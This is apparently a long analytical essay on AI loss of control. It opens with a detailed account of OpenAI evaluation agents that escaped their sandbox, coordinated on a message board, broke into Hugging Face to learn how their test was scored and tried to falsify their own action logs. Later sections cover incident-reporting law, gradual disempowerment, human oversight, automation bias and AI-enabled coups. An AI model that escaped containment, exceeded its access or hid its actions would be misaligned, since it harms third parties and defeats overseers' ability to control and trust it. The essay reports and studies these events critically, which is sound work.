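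An OpenAI team noticed both developments around that time. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board again, and they decided they did not need to stop the test responsible. The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, removed the access the agents had gained, and resumed its tests on 7 July. Even then, the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board or understand what it meant.

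The tests measured how well models could hack, so OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards on the models it offers customers. On 8 July, agents rebuilt the message board and got back onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, removed the intruders and announced the attack on 16 July, when it still did not know whose agents they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, but no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models on its site.

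OpenAI's agents had meanwhile gained administrator access to a cluster of computers on the company's own research network. OpenAI began investigating only after an alert on 19 July. It connected its agents to the attack the next day, told Hugging Face, and made this public on 21 July.

Press accounts disagree on several of these facts. Fortune (2026) dated the earliest events to 7 May and the entry into Hugging Face to 9 July. OpenAI's report dates an agent's first, failed attempt to break into the package service to 8 May, and the Hugging Face break-in to 11 July. Fortune's July date probably comes from Hugging Face's own log, which Schneier (2026) partly reproduces in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The log begins early on 9 July, but it includes the preparatory stage, when the agents were working their way through other companies' infrastructure. The 11 July date also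 fits Hugging Face's statement that the agents spent about two and a half days inside.

Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over four and a half days. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says they carried out more than 17,000 within hours, but Hugging Face's analysis took hours, not the actions themselves. OpenAI names two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased research model, which did most of the work. KQED cites a Bloomberg report that three were involved. A third model did take part on 19 July, but only in OpenAI's own systems.

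The best evidence on what the agents were trying to do comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how their test was scored. Many news stories said that they wanted to steal the answers, but they had already worked out how to produce those. However, many had impossible tasks and believed that the scoring program would check how they had got their answers. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

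The agents' reasoning also described their actions as going too far. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent that reasoned, "This is arguably unauthorized," before concluding that the goal was still a solution. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. They did not examine how the company had responded, so public knowledge of the missed signals in May comes mostly from OpenAI itself.

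OpenAI stopped the evaluation on 20 July. By 23 July it had shut down the research model's family and locked away the weights, except for one version that it overlooked until 29 July. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon after OpenAI's announcement, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. California's attorney general opened an investigation. OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, although it had opposed a stricter predecessor of that law.

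### Which definitions the incident meets

OpenAI's detailed chronology makes it possible to ask both whether the incident meets each definition and when it first did.

| Definition | Did the incident meet it? | Earliest date |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes, in several ways | 8 May, when an agent tried to break into the package service |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, because OpenAI could not reliably direct the agents | 26 May, when agents reached the internet |
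| RAND | Probably, if the consequences were "potentially catastrophic" | 11 July, when agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Singapore Consensus | No, because OpenAI had a clear path to regaining control | Never |
| International AI Safety Report | No, because recovery was neither impossible nor extremely costly | Never |
| SB 53 | No, according to the state | Never |

The EU entry depends on the word "reliably". OpenAI corrected the agents' behaviour on 5 and 6 July, but by 8 July they had found another way out. OpenAI never lost the ability to shut them down, but it didn't stop the evaluation until 55 days after their first unauthorised internet access. In terms of the control loop, sensing worked some of the time but deciding failed, so the off switch was of little use until OpenAI stopped the evaluation.

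The Safety Report's definition gives the right answer if the question is whether humanity faced a catastrophe. Rebuilding a cluster and halting a model's training are expensive, but OpenAI regained control within days of trying to. It was also lucky that its agents were trying to pass a test. Agents trying to keep themselves running on other people's computers might have been much harder to stop.

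These definitions mostly describe a system from its operators' perspective, so they hardly cover Hugging Face's position. The company could not direct, correct or shut down the agents, only expel them, and it had fewer ways to respond than it expected. When its staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the models' safety guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines instead.

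The break-in is almost certainly a deviation on Stix and colleagues' scale, since nobody has reported damage anywhere near $1.4 billion. That puts it in the same class as the wiped database, which seems wrong for an event that OpenAI called a warning to the world. The scale measures the damage an event did, but the break-in matters mostly for what it revealed about the next such event. Their practical advice fits this case much better. The package service was an affordance that the agents needed for some tasks, but nobody had thought through what else they could do with it. The agents also shared one set of credentials for it, which made it easier for them to communicate.

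Whether SB 53 applies is less clear than the state's answer suggests. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, but the fourth does not, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. It applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, not an attack on a real company.

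Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. California's emergency office told legislators on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Sixteen days later, METR reported that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and had succeeded in parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, always on a small scale. This is fairly good evidence of deception. It is still debatable whether it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and a developer that would rather not report the incident can always argue that it doesn't.

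### What a law should count

A law that required a report whenever a system met the Hawley–Blumenthal definition would have required OpenAI to report its problem two months before the break-in, but it would also cover many other incidents. In May, METR reported 44 incidents in which agents inside four AI companies had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. A state office could read 44 reports, but not one for every time a chatbot in ordinary use ignores an instruction. Stix and colleagues worry that such "crying wolf" would make people sceptical of the real danger. The emergency office similarly defends SB 53 by saying the law is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. The senators' bill mostly avoids this problem because it uses the definition to tell the Department of Energy what to evaluate.

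Narrow definitions, by contrast, trigger reports too late. If a developer has to report a loss of control only after somebody is hurt, the authorities will often learn little that the public doesn't already know. The Safety Report's definition would be an even worse trigger, because by the time an event meets it, recovery is extremely difficult, if not impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts that definition to plan for the worst cases, which it suits, but it is unlikely to give early warning.

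A broad definition isn't enough either, as the European case shows. The break-in fits the Code's definition of loss of control, but as Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, it probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules because the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. The research model never went on the market, but the exemption is less clear for GPT-5.6 Sol, since OpenAI sells a version of it with more safeguards. OpenAI did file a European report about a separate case, in which its agents hijacked a German wiki. But according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, no reporting deadline clearly applies when nobody can show concrete harm.

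Arnold and Llerena would no longer require proof of deception or loss of control before a developer has to file a report. They argue that regulators often cannot tell whether a model deceived anyone until they have the information that a report is supposed to provide. Deception or loss of control would still be enough to require a report, but so would an event that is unexpected, that reveals advanced capabilities in fields such as hacking or biology, or that exposes a failure of the developer's safeguards. They would keep these reports easy to file and reserve heavier duties for a narrower set of events.

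This is a better trigger than any of the six definitions, and OpenAI's agents would have met it in May. An early report might still not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's own staff saw the message board and did not grasp its significance, and a state official with a one-paragraph summary would probably have done no better. Early reports help only if they contain enough detail and someone competent reads them.

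The trigger also needs a limit, or "unexpected" will again lead to many trivial reports. Stix and colleagues' three factors could provide that limit. A chatbot that ignores an instruction about a recipe has almost no ability to affect anything. An agent can do much more if its safeguards are off, it has the skills to hack and it has a route out of its test environment. A company can establish these facts on the day of the incident, without first working out what the agent intended or how much damage it might have done.

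## Handing over tasks and handing over authority

OpenAI lost control of its agents by accident, but people also hand control to AI on purpose when they let it write code, screen job applicants or pick a route. Most of this delegation does no harm. Amodei argued in his post of 25 November, reprinted by NDTV Profit, that people can automate a great deal as long as they never let AI govern them. He thinks his critics confuse an AI that runs the world with one that drives a car, designs a cancer drug or writes software from start to finish.

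Amodei didn't set the argument out step by step, but it seems to need four premises:

1. When people let AI do a task, they still set the goal and can change it.
2. To govern is to set goals and rules for other people and hold them to the result.
3. Nobody may do that without legitimacy, however good their decisions are.
4. Legitimacy comes from democratic processes among people, so an AI that took over government would have none.

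If all four are true, automating a task can be acceptable even when government by AI is not. Better models don't weaken this argument, because it doesn't depend on the claim that AI would govern badly.

The first premise is the weak one, as Amodei's own exceptions show. He would limit the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, which might then improve faster than people can control or adjust to. He is also wary of letting AI do alignment research unchecked, because people may not be able to trust its work. Both are tasks by his own definition, yet either could take away people's ability to set the goal. So handing over some tasks also hands over authority, and his distinction provides no way to recognise which ones. The premise also treats each task separately, while the most developed argument against it concerns what happens when people hand over thousands.

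### How harmless delegations could add up

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose their influence over society without any AI seizing power or plotting to. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have never been able to function without people. AI could remove this dependence, which is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

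In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to workers. People earn money by making what others want and then spend it on what they want themselves, which keeps production roughly in line with human wishes. If AI does the work, workers lose most of that income. Each firm still has good reasons to switch, since AI can work without rest, is cheap to copy, and requires no minimum wage or social security contributions. Firms and students also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which makes the switch harder to avoid.

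The pressure would start early. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, expects workers to compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against autonomous agents. Pay may be a poor warning sign, because in a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has automated everything. In the milder of two outcomes they describe, relative disempowerment, people are richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the harsher one, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

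**Culture.** Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. This limited the harm, though very imperfectly. Once AI systems write, select and increasingly read most of what circulates, an idea could flourish even if the people exposed to it do badly. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", the volatile and sometimes manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text became training data. Models from other companies could later adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

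Governments need citizens to pay taxes, run the administration and serve in the police and army. Rulers know that soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could generate the revenue and do the work of officials, police and soldiers. The result might resemble countries that live on oil money, where governments need their citizens' taxes less and can become less responsive to them. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law means.

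Problems in each of the three domains also undermine remedies for the others. If a government replaced lost wages by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, its citizens would depend on it, but it would no longer depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. All this could happen without anyone putting AI in charge of a country. Amodei's first premise could be true of each delegation and still be false of all of them together.

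### Would people let it happen?

The researcher Tom Davidson accepts parts of this but doubts that all of humanity would lose out. In rough notes entitled *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, he points out that people own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax them. He expects power to end up instead with a small group, including the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies. He can't see why a few dozen people with truthful AI advisers would compete until they had lost everything. He guesses that, if AI is aligned, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

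People can own something without controlling it, however. Britain still collects taxes through His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King has practically no say in what it collects or how the government spends the money. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, makes a similar point about the English aristocracy in an interview with Wiblin. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. The monarchy is a weaker comparison because English kings didn't simply drift into their ceremonial role; Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The aristocrats fit better because new wealth could overtake them without anyone seizing their estates.

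Davidson is probably right about who would lose power first and who might keep it. But losing influence to a few thousand shareholders and officials would still disempower nearly everyone else. He accepts that this could happen without a coup, through markets and competition alone, so he and Kulveit and colleagues mostly disagree about whether the few people at the top would lose power too.

On culture, Davidson argues that people with money will decide what gets made, even if AI makes it. This is less reassuring if what people watch and read shapes their tastes, as suggested by the experiment on X in which an algorithmic feed moved users' political attitudes. On the state, *How to Count AIs* (2026) gives the most common answer, that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They may well keep that power in law, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026)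 warns that formal authority could outlast effective influence. Voting gives citizens less influence when the government needs little else from them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, that the story leaves out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds the decline but hardly any that slows it. Jedlička finds it sociologically implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, because people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He expects serious conflict, possibly before the most advanced AI arrives, and calls such a break a "social singularity". Klarna's decision to rehire staff after automating too much is a small example of the corrective feedback he has in mind.

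Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, which would weaken the resistance. Neither side can show which kind of feedback is stronger. Jedlička makes a smooth and quiet decline look less likely, but people can also resist and lose. His main historical example, weapons, isn't very encouraging. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's idea that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. Between the mid-nineteenth and mid-twentieth centuries, armies went from muzzle-loading guns to nuclear weapons.

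Davidson also argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, with much better knowledge than anyone has today. This is a good reason not to lock in detailed remedies now, but only if people can later take back what they have delegated. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) explains why they may not be able to. Once AI sets the pace of business, companies need more AI to keep up, and switching it off becomes as disruptive as switching off the power grid. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats reversibility as decisive. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives and the rules, and disempowerment becomes permanent only when they also lose every realistic means of restoring their influence.

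### Three ways to lose power

Some of this disagreement comes from using one word for several losses. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates three:

- Domination is illegitimate power over someone. A basketball coach has power over the players but does not dominate them, because they consent and the coach uses it for their good.
- Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build a good life, including food, shelter and friendships.
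- Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Bales wrote about AI systems that seize power, and he guesses that they won't seek it insatiably. The distinctions apply equally well to gradual change. Prosperous people in a society run by machines would be disenfranchised without being incapacitated, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment. The few powerful owners Davidson describes might dominate everyone else while humanity, through them, kept its influence over civilisation.

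Amodei's argument is strongest against domination because it depends on legitimacy. It applies less to disenfranchisement, which may not require a ruler. Bales notes that many AI systems with modest goals, each using a little power, might together disenfranchise people even if none of them aimed to. He leaves that possibility aside because modelling so many interacting systems would take a separate paper.

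### Meaningful human control

Diplomats and campaigners had to make a similar distinction for weapons long before the dispute among the AI companies. Many agreed that people must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but not on what made control meaningful. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that putting a person "in the loop" isn't enough, because that person may do nothing more than press a button when a light comes on. Under their definition, a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions, tracking and tracing.

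Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and facts, so that if either had been different, its behavior would have changed in the right way. Suppose a commander wants to hit a military target but would call off the strike if children were present. A weapon that tracks those reasons must be able to detect children and hold its fire when they are there. Good results are not enough to show tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake. Somebody then discovered that it relied on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

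Tracing means that an outcome leads back to at least one person, somewhere in the chain of design and use, who properly understands the system and its moral significance. That person does not have to be in control at the critical moment. A drunk driver may be unable to steer when the crash happens, but is responsible because of the earlier decision to drink. Similarly, a pilot should check beforehand whether an automatic collision-avoidance system will allow the right response in an emergency. If the designers made that check impossible, they are responsible instead.

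This standard permits a lot of autonomy, since nobody has to approve each action. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that a system can be under meaningful human control while pursuing the wrong values, and that people will disagree about whose reasons it should track. For the same reason, the standard does not prevent gradual disempowerment. Every AI system in an economy could track its owner's reasons, with a competent manager answering for each one, while the public lost its influence.

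### Do human overseers catch the errors?

European law makes part of this idea a duty. Article 14 of the AI Act, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires developers to build "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and overrule its output, and stop it safely with a button or similar control. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though governments can exempt the police and border authorities. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the uses that the Act lists and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own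 safety laws.

Article 14 also requires that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. Experiments give good reason to doubt that awareness is enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

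| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the experts went wrong on more than half of the images that came with a bad suggestion. These were doctors doing their own job, with the image in front of them. A real product would probably make far fewer mistakes than this one, so the experiment is little guide to how often patients would come to harm. It is more useful for judging what a human check is worth when the machine fails. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, compared people in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People without the aid did better at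 monitoring. Those with it missed events that it didn't flag, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and fully reliable instruments.

An overseer in a real job may have less information. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* lists too little information, too little time and a habit of passively accepting what a machine proposes as problems for overseers. The UK AI Security Institute also found in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

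Article 14 could still be useful, but much depends on how regulators test for compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of methods, from simple checklists to expensive trials of whether the oversight works. A checklist would confirm that a system has a stop button and that someone overseeing it has read about automation bias. A trial could copy the mammography experiment by planting known errors and counting how many the overseers catch. For systems that affect people's health or livelihood, a regulator would learn little without a trial.

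### Five delegations of rising difficulty

The arguments so far suggest asking, before handing a task to AI, whether people can still judge the result, change the goal, and take the task back. People become less able to do these things as the tasks get harder.

| Task | Judge the result? | Change the goal? | Take the task back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a car | Yes, from crash statistics | Yes | Yes, while enough people can drive |
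| Medical triage | Partly | Yes, if the hospital knows what the goal is | Yes, while staff keep the skill |
| Firing a weapon | Often only afterwards | Before launch, perhaps not after it | Hardly, unless opponents do the same |
| Setting interest rates | Slowly, and with much dispute | Yes, by law | Probably, but the skills may have gone |
| Building the next AI model | Less and less | Only if people can tell what goals the new model has | Perhaps not |

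A self-driving car fits Amodei's distinction best. The passenger picks the destination, and anyone can compare crash rates. In 2016, a driver died when a car in autonomous mode failed to distinguish a white truck from the sky, but the failure was visible and other people could learn from it. But the software also sets how fast the car passes a school and how much room it leaves a cyclist. Across millions of cars, such choices amount to traffic rules, and a legislature may want to make them itself.

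**Medical triage** involves deciding whose need counts for more, though it looks like a clerical task. A hospital that buys a ranking model without asking what it optimises has delegated that moral choice without noticing. The results are also hard to judge, because nobody sees what would have happened to a patient placed elsewhere in the queue. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study with physicians, includes in its full title the complaint that the AI "only shows me one road". A triage nurse who saw two defensible rankings, and the reason they differ, could judge between them.

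**An autonomous weapon** selects and attacks targets without human intervention after someone launches it. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition, people could in principle keep meaningful control over such a weapon if it responded well enough to the relevant reasons and someone was responsible for what it did. The Holy See disagrees and holds that no machine should control life and death, however good it becomes. Amodei thinks democracies may one day need such weapons, but says Anthropic refused to let its existing models power them even when it faced legal sanctions.

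Weapons also fit awkwardly into his distinction between tasks and authority. If governing means holding people to rules, then killing them is an extreme way of governing, and it seems strange to call that a task. But the authority doesn't necessarily pass to the AI. Replacing soldiers with machines removes the soldiers' power to refuse, which leaves more authority with whoever gives the orders. Taking the task back is harder still. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) observes that a government that declines to adopt superior military AI may look irresponsible, so each country waits for the others to decline first.

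**Setting interest rates** is a task democracies already delegate to unelected central bankers. The law sets the goal and can change it, which seems to satisfy the first premise. But the US Federal Reserve must pursue both stable prices and maximum employment, so whoever sets the rate also decides how much unemployment to accept for lower inflation. The effects take a year or more to appear and mix with those of other economic events, so a bad decision is hard to tell from bad luck. Central bankers can at least explain their decisions to a legislature and lose their jobs.

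A central bank's rate-setting committee could in practice hand over authority to an AI that only gave advice. After ten years of good advice, the committee would need unusual nerve to overrule it, and the staff who once made the forecasts might have left. The bank could guard against this by having a team choose a hypothetical interest rate without the AI a few times a year, and publishing how the team did.

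**Building the next AI model** is different because people will then delegate all the other tasks to that model. Claude made over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September, but people may still choose which experiments to run and whether to release the result. Anthropic puts the limit of safe delegation somewhere beyond its current practice. Amodei wrote that the company doubts Claude could safely produce one frontier model after another "without meaningful human supervision or understanding". That is an important admission from a company that benefits from the speed of delegation. It doesn't specify how much supervision is meaningful, and if Claude both writes the code and helps people check it, a company could pass the limit without anyone noticing.

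The mammography results are worrying here. If experienced doctors follow a wrong suggestion about an image they can see, engineers may do no better with code they have no time to read. A mistake about the new model's goals would also affect every later task, including building that model's successor. Legislators have proposed banning this kind of self-improvement. Amodei's post supports possible limits, and in this case he has himself abandoned his first premise.

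### Would superintelligent agents absorb power?

The physicist Anthony Aguirre thinks the answer to all three questions becomes no once AI is far more capable than people. In the title of his essay *Control Inversion*, announced in Keep The Future Human's *Executive summary*, he writes that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* gives his reasons.

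Aguirre begins with a chief executive who has to use AI to make decisions faster because competitors do. The AI's advice keeps being good, until the executive's job is just clicking "yes, go ahead". Speed makes this worse. Someone can run a large company without knowing everything that happens in it, but probably not if everyone else there works a hundred times as fast. With superintelligence, Aguirre writes, people would be like a fern trying to control General Motors. Even if the company's bylaws required it to do what the fern wants, the two are too different for the fern to have meaningful control. He extends the analogy to the plan of having each AI model align the next. The fern charms a first-grader, who writes instructions for a second-grader, and so on up to the chief executive. Every step seems to work, but General Motors will end up caring about ferns only as much as its executives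 and shareholders already do.

Aguirre also appeals to Ashby's law of requisite variety, but the law doesn't support his claim that his conclusion "approaches a mathematical fact". He uses the popular version of the law, which drops Ashby's assumption about repeated outcomes, and people need only keep the outcomes acceptable.

The best reply to Aguirre adds two points. Bales shows that a gain in power for one party need not be a loss for another. A researcher who cures cancer becomes rich and influential, but also leaves other people more able to live as they want. Davidson argues that aligned AI could increase people's effective control over what happens, because it would be better informed and less selfish than they are. People would then have the control of outcomes that Chin and colleagues care about, even if they didn't command the AI directly. Unlike a fern, people can also say what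 they want and notice when they don't get it.

This reply defeats the claim that superintelligence must absorb power, but it works only if the agents are aligned and people can find that out before they depend on them. Aguirre concedes that a completely obedient system is conceivable but says nobody knows how to build one. Bales adds that using power changes the world for everyone else, so even a gain in power that takes nothing from others at first can later disempower them. People are bad at catching the errors of much simpler machines, so those who want to hand authority to such agents should have to show how anyone would detect a mistake.

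In *Engineering the future*, part of Keep The Future Human, Aguirre suggests building AI systems together with mathematical proofs that they have certain properties, for instance that a person can shut them down. Engineers can already do this for short programs and simple properties, and AI that writes proofs could make it possible for more complex ones. A proof that a system can be shut down would show that people are able to stop it, but not whether they could manage without it.

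## Whose control, and why it should matter

An off switch gives control to whoever holds it, and that may not be the people who live with the results. When someone demands that "people" stay in control, the word could mean a company, a government, a people, an alliance of countries or humanity as a whole. When one of these gains control, another often loses it.

Suppose a company lets a government use its model for anything the law allows. Control of the system then passes from the company to the government. If the government uses the model to watch its own citizens, they lose some of their ability to organise against it, even though the AI has obeyed its operator throughout. Countries can also lose control to one another. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a coalition of democracies that would share AI chips and chipmaking equipment with each other but deny them to adversaries.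 This would give members more control over their future and leave the countries outside with less. Allies aren't guaranteed a say either, since a US export directive of June 2026 affected allied countries whose citizens can't vote in American elections. A treaty that slowed AI development everywhere might give humanity as a whole more control, but it would do so by taking decisions about the pace of development away from individual companies and governments.

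### How AI could concentrate power

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that a project to build superintelligence could turn into something like a world government without anyone having planned it. Whoever builds a superintelligence must decide whom it obeys or which written principles it follows, and the obvious final authority is the project's own governing board. Superintelligent labour might soon make up over 99% of the economy, and whoever controlled it could then control the world. The board might hand power back, for example by publishing the model, but that would also be the board's decision.

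The argument depends on one project pulling well ahead. MacAskill makes the argument conditional on AI rapidly improving its own software for a sustained period. If several projects stay within a few months of each other, no board can dictate to the others, though a few boards could together still hold most of the power.

A small group could also use AI to seize a state. In MacAskill's summary, *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways this could happen. Developers could make government AI loyal to one leader instead of to an institution. They could give it loyalties that nobody can detect. Or a few people could keep the best tools for strategy, hacking and weapons design to themselves. Plotters with such AI would no longer depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse to help.

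The remedies MacAskill lists would all spread control more widely. AI systems would have to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, and security measures would limit even senior executives' access to the models. The armed forces would buy AI from several suppliers, with oversight from more than one branch of government. Amodei worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and he points to the East India Company, which took on the powers of a state.

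### Pettit's test of popular control

The philosopher Philip Pettit offers a way to judge whether a people controls its government. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he argues that freedom means having no master, not even a kind one. Someone whose master lets them do as they please is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. A government that can coerce its citizens is a master in this sense unless they control it, and Pettit sets three conditions for that control:

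- It must be equally shared, so that every citizen has the same opportunity to influence the government.
- It must be unconditioned, which means that the citizens' influence doesn't depend on the goodwill of the government or of anyone else.
- It must be efficacious, or strong enough that citizens who lose on some issue can put it down to bad luck and not to a hostile will.

A national programme could build a country's most capable AI in secret, under the head of government. Elections would continue, so citizens would still formally share control equally. But only a few officials would know what the AI could do, and they could use it when arguing with everyone else. As a partial remedy, Amodei suggests that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

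The programme does worst on the second condition. Once the government no longer needs its citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, it will respect an election result only as long as it wants to. Popular control is efficacious only if legislators and judges can change what the programme does, and they can hardly do that without knowing what it is doing.

A company that governs its own models fails Pettit's test more plainly. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. The trust may well restrain the executives, but citizens don't choose its members and cannot dismiss them, so even a wise trust would resemble Pettit's kind master. Pettit devised the test for governments, though, which people cannot easily leave, whereas a customer can switch to another company's model. That defence weakens once employers, hospitals and public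 offices rely on a model, because the people they deal with cannot opt out. The public then needs the law to control the company, which helps only if the public also controls the government.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the U.S. government fought over who should control the use of an AI model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out facts that neither side disputes. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and couldn't see what the military did with the model. The Pentagon had not treated the limits as a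 security risk. It gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave the company three days to agree. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, and so a danger to national security, or he might treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude.

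Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, and gave different reasons for the two limits. He defended the surveillance limit mainly by arguing that the law has not caught up with AI. The government may buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can now assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. His main argument for the weapons limit was closer to a manufacturer's warning about its own product, that current models are not reliable enough.

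On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. On 3 March he designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws, which is why two courts have ruled on the designation.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
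|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation upheld, 2–1 |
| Must the risk involve hostile intent? | Yes | No (the dissenting judge thought yes) |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish Anthropic's criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction in force | Exclusion from Pentagon supply chain in force |

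In California, Judge Rita Lin found the government's evidence slim. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, and it had since backed away from the central claim, that Anthropic had backdoor access to models in military use. The day after the designation, the memorandum's author, Emil Michael, had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" on their draft contract, which makes it hard to believe that he saw Anthropic as a saboteur.

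Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, drew the opposite conclusion from the timeline, in a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding without reprisal. The Pentagon kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January, and acted only when the talks failed.

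Katsas is probably right that the refusal triggered the action. But a refused contract term doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor couldn't use it for work unrelated to defence. Those measures look like punishment. The Washington ruling doesn't revive them, and ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling leaves Anthropic's products available to the rest of the government. The courts directly contradict each other only about the motive for the 3 March designation.

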